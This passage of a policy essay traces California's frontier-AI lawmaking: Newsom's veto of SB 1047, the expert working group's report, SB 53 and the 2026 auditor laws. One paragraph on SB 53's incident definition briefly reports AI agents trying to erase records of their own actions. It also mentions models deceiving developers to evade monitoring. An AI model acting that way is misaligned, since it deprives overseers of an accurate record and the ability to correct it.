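In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* of 29 September 2024, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the view that the state should leave the subject to the federal government. He objected to the bill's design. He wrote that a rule based on cost and computing power could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data, and would hold a large model to strict standards even when it did something basic. He wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do.

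Wiener replied that Newsom's veto message faulted the bill both for doing too little and for doing too much, according to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*. He had a point. If small models are as dangerous as large ones, the natural remedy is a wider law, but Newsom also worried about curtailing innovation. The state's Chamber of Commerce objected more bluntly on economic grounds, thanking the governor and saying the bill would have stifled AI innovation and put California's position as its global hub at "tremendous risk" (CalChamber, 2024).

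Newsom named no scientist from either camp. His point about smaller models is a forecast, similar to the one Sara Hooker made that summer when she argued against compute thresholds. His point about settings is similar to Ng's. He could have found a distinguished computer scientist to support either signing or vetoing the bill.

### The working group

Newsom asked Li and two others to lead a study of how California should govern AI. The others were Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court who runs the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Chayes, a mathematical physicist by training who heads Berkeley's college of computing. Their task was to produce a science-based analysis of where frontier models were heading and what risks they carried, according to a statement by the Governor of California (2025) that closely follows the wording of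 the veto.

The governor had picked an opponent of SB 1047 to advise him on its replacement, but the wider group was more mixed. Rishi Bommasani, who later proposed the trials at NeurIPS, and Scott Singer of Carnegie led the writing. The law professors Daniel Ho and Jonathan Zittrain were among the advisers. Two dozen named reviewers read a draft, including Bengio and Lessig, who had signed the letter supporting SB 1047; Arvind Narayanan, who regards AI as a normal technology; and Janet Napolitano, a former US secretary of homeland security.

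The group published the draft on 18 March 2025 and received more than 60 comments through an online form, with universities, businesses and non-profits each supplying at least a quarter. Commenters disagreed about compute thresholds, although everyone who mentioned them admitted serious flaws, and the group sharpened its criticism of relying on compute alone. It also added a legal warning that an AI researcher drafting alone could easily have missed. A company might challenge a disclosure law under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech, and courts are more likely to uphold a duty to publish plain facts than one to publish opinions.

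The final version of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), published on 17 June 2025, took no position on any bill. It offered principles under the motto "trust but verify". It covered only frontier models and did not address jobs or the environmental effects of data centers.

They based their case for more disclosure partly on an index of 14 large developers. On average, the developers scored 34% for openness about training data, 31% for how they reduce risks and 15% for what their models do in the world. The group wanted companies to publish more on all three, and on security and pre-release testing. They also wanted independent testing, because a company can disclose only what it knows. Many companies' terms of service forbid such testing, and a researcher who finds a flaw may lose access or face a lawsuit. The group therefore recommended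 a safe harbor, a legal protection for outsiders who test models in good faith.

The group noted that a company can break its own safety policy without breaking any law, so an employee who reports this may have no whistleblower protection if the law covers only reports of illegal conduct. It wanted incident reporting to be compulsory for developers and voluntary for users. It advised starting with a narrow definition of an incident, because agencies in other fields had been overwhelmed by trivial reports. It did not write that definition, though some commenters had complained that the draft lacked one.

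The group accepted compute only as a first filter. It was also wary of thresholds based on company size, since a small firm such as China's DeepSeek can build an influential model. For any threshold, it asked how early a developer can tell that the rule applies, how easily anyone can measure the quantity, and whether an outsider can check the result. It wanted officials to be able to change both the quantity being measured and the cutoff.

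### SB 53 beside the advice

Newsom signed Wiener's second bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed the first. The table compares the group's advice with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and shows how much of that advice was already in the 2024 bill.

| The group's advice | SB 53 | Outcome | In SB 1047? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish how the company manages risks and secures its models | Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it | Adopted | Yes |
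| Publish the results of tests before release | Large developers must publish summaries and may redact them | Adopted | No, developers had only to record the results and tell the attorney general |
| Publish where training data came from and what effects models have | Nothing | Dropped | No |
| Have outsiders assess the risks | Large developers must say how far outsiders took part | Weakened | A yearly outside audit of compliance |
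| Protect independent researchers who test models | Nothing | Dropped | No |
| Protect employees who report dangers that break no law | Yes, for staff whose job is to manage the risks | Adopted for a narrow group | Yes, and some contractors and unpaid advisers too |
| Compulsory incident reports from developers, voluntary ones from users | Both | Adopted | Developers only |
| Don't rely on compute alone | 10²⁶ operations, plus $500 million in yearly revenue for the heavier duties | Weakened | 10²⁶ operations plus $100 million in training cost |
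| Let officials update the threshold | A state department recommends changes each year | Weakened | An agency could change the compute figure itself |

Other laws partly cover two of the gaps. California already required some disclosure of training data, and its general whistleblower law still protects employees outside the narrow group when they report a violation.

The group's influence is clearest in the clause on changing the threshold. When the Department of Technology recommends changes, it must consider how early a developer can tell that the law applies, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. These are the group's three questions, almost unchanged. The legislature's findings also name the group and repeat some of its principles nearly word for word, but findings impose no duties.

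The power to update the threshold shrank late in the process. The bill's sponsors argued in a letter, quoted in the Senate Rules Committee's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), that SB 53 followed the group's advice because it let the attorney general change the definition of a large developer by regulation. The final text gives nobody that power. If the department finds that 10²⁶ is no longer the right number, it has to write to the legislature, which would need to pass another bill to change it.

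SB 53, which Newsom signed, also defines an incident so narrowly that it may not cover the Hugging Face attack that alarmed Congress, even if the models involved were above the threshold. The law requires a report, usually within 15 days, if a loss of control causes death or injury, or if a catastrophic risk comes to pass, which means more than 50 people dead or seriously hurt or over $1 billion of damage. The attack had no such result. Another clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke deception, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents did try to erase records of what they had done, but it is arguable whether the clause applies. The vetoed SB 1047 would probably have covered the attack, because it counted any critical failure of technical controls that demonstrably raised the risk of critical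 harm.

Little is known about how SB 53 has worked since it took effect in January 2026. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the first anonymised summary is not due until 1 January 2027, so outsiders cannot yet see how many reports there are or what they contain. The state's Department of Justice expected to need eight extra staff and about $2 million a year. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company subject to all of the law's duties.

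### Auditors in 2026

California returned to outside assessment a year later, when Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, sets criteria for independent verification organisations, which can apply for a state credential. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a public register of AI auditors by 2029 and bars anyone not on it from auditing compliance with state law. "We cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework," Bauer-Kahan said, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

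Neither law requires a developer to have an audit, so the CBS headline is misleading. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that one of the laws instead offers an incentive: an audit can help a company limit its legal liability for harm. Strict independence rules bar auditors from reviewing their own earlier work or assigning anyone who, in the previous 12 months, held a position of responsibility at the audited company for the matter under audit.

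These rules would address some of the doubts about testers who depend on the companies they test. But an audit under the new laws checks whether a company has the controls that state law requires. SB 53 mostly requires a company to follow a framework it wrote itself, so an auditor could confirm that a developer had followed its framework even if the framework was weak.

OpenAI supported both bills and urged Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" national requirements, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed the bills, objecting that California was setting up its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. In 2025, commenters on the working group's draft had made the related point that testers had no agreed standards to follow. OpenAI had opposed SB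 1047, so its support in 2026 was a real change, although the new bills put little burden on the company because the new duties fall on auditors.

On 18 September, six days after Dario Amodei's essay on pacing, Newsom ordered state agencies to put parts of the two laws into effect about a year early. Mondaq reports that he also convened a new expert group to recommend ways to strengthen the state's AI safety laws. The order raises the possibility of placing verification organisations inside frontier companies and of a government-verified kill switch. At the end of the month he signed further AI laws. *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced that they included worker protections, a subject the 2025 group had left out.

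### Why the second bill became law

The mixed panel had advantages over the six famous scientists who had taken sides, though these may not fully explain why it seemed to succeed where they had failed. Li and Bengio could both contribute to a document that endorsed no bill, lawyers could say which disclosures would survive in court, and Newsom could hardly dismiss the conclusions of people he had chosen.

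But the legislature did not need persuading, since it had already passed SB 1047 by margins similar to those for SB 53. SB 53 passed the Assembly by 45 to 7 and the Senate by 29 to 8, according to the Senate Rules Committee and LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). An early version of SB 53, without the duties to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, had passed the Senate by 37 to 0 before the group finished its work. The bills' fates differed because the governor vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53.

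The simplest rival explanation is that SB 53 required much less of companies. It has no shutdown requirement, no ban on releasing a dangerous model, no compulsory audit and no new board, and its fines are far smaller. Its sponsors told legislators that its requirements were minimal compared with what large developers were already doing voluntarily. Anthropic endorsed the bill. The Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade associations still opposed it, though they had less to object to.

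Newsom's reasons for the veto support this explanation, because SB 53 has the same features he objected to. It uses the same computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations, excludes the small models he had worried could be dangerous, and applies regardless of how people use a system. If those objections had been decisive, he should have vetoed SB 53 too. A more generous reading is that he could accept a crude threshold once it triggered mostly paperwork, much as Heim and Koessler advise. On that reading too, the lighter duties made the difference.

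The two explanations are hard to separate because the group recommended the lighter approach. The group may have changed Newsom's mind, or given him a respectable reason to sign a bill he would have signed anyway. Models also became more capable that year, and the group added new evidence of risk between its draft and final reports. New York adopted a broadly similar law soon afterwards without first convening a comparable group, which is slight evidence against the group's importance, though New York's legislators could borrow from California's text.

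The individual endorsements did not necessarily fail either. The scientists who argued for SB 1047 helped it reach the governor's desk, and without the bill there would have been no veto and probably no working group. The group can safely be credited only with improving some of the drafting, most visibly the questions to ask about a threshold. It left the toughest requirements of 2024 out of its advice.

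The expert group that Newsom convened in September 2026 could be a better test. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so if the group recommends evaluators inside companies or a verified kill switch, and the companies object, the next governor will have to choose between the advice of a mixed panel and the wishes of the industry.
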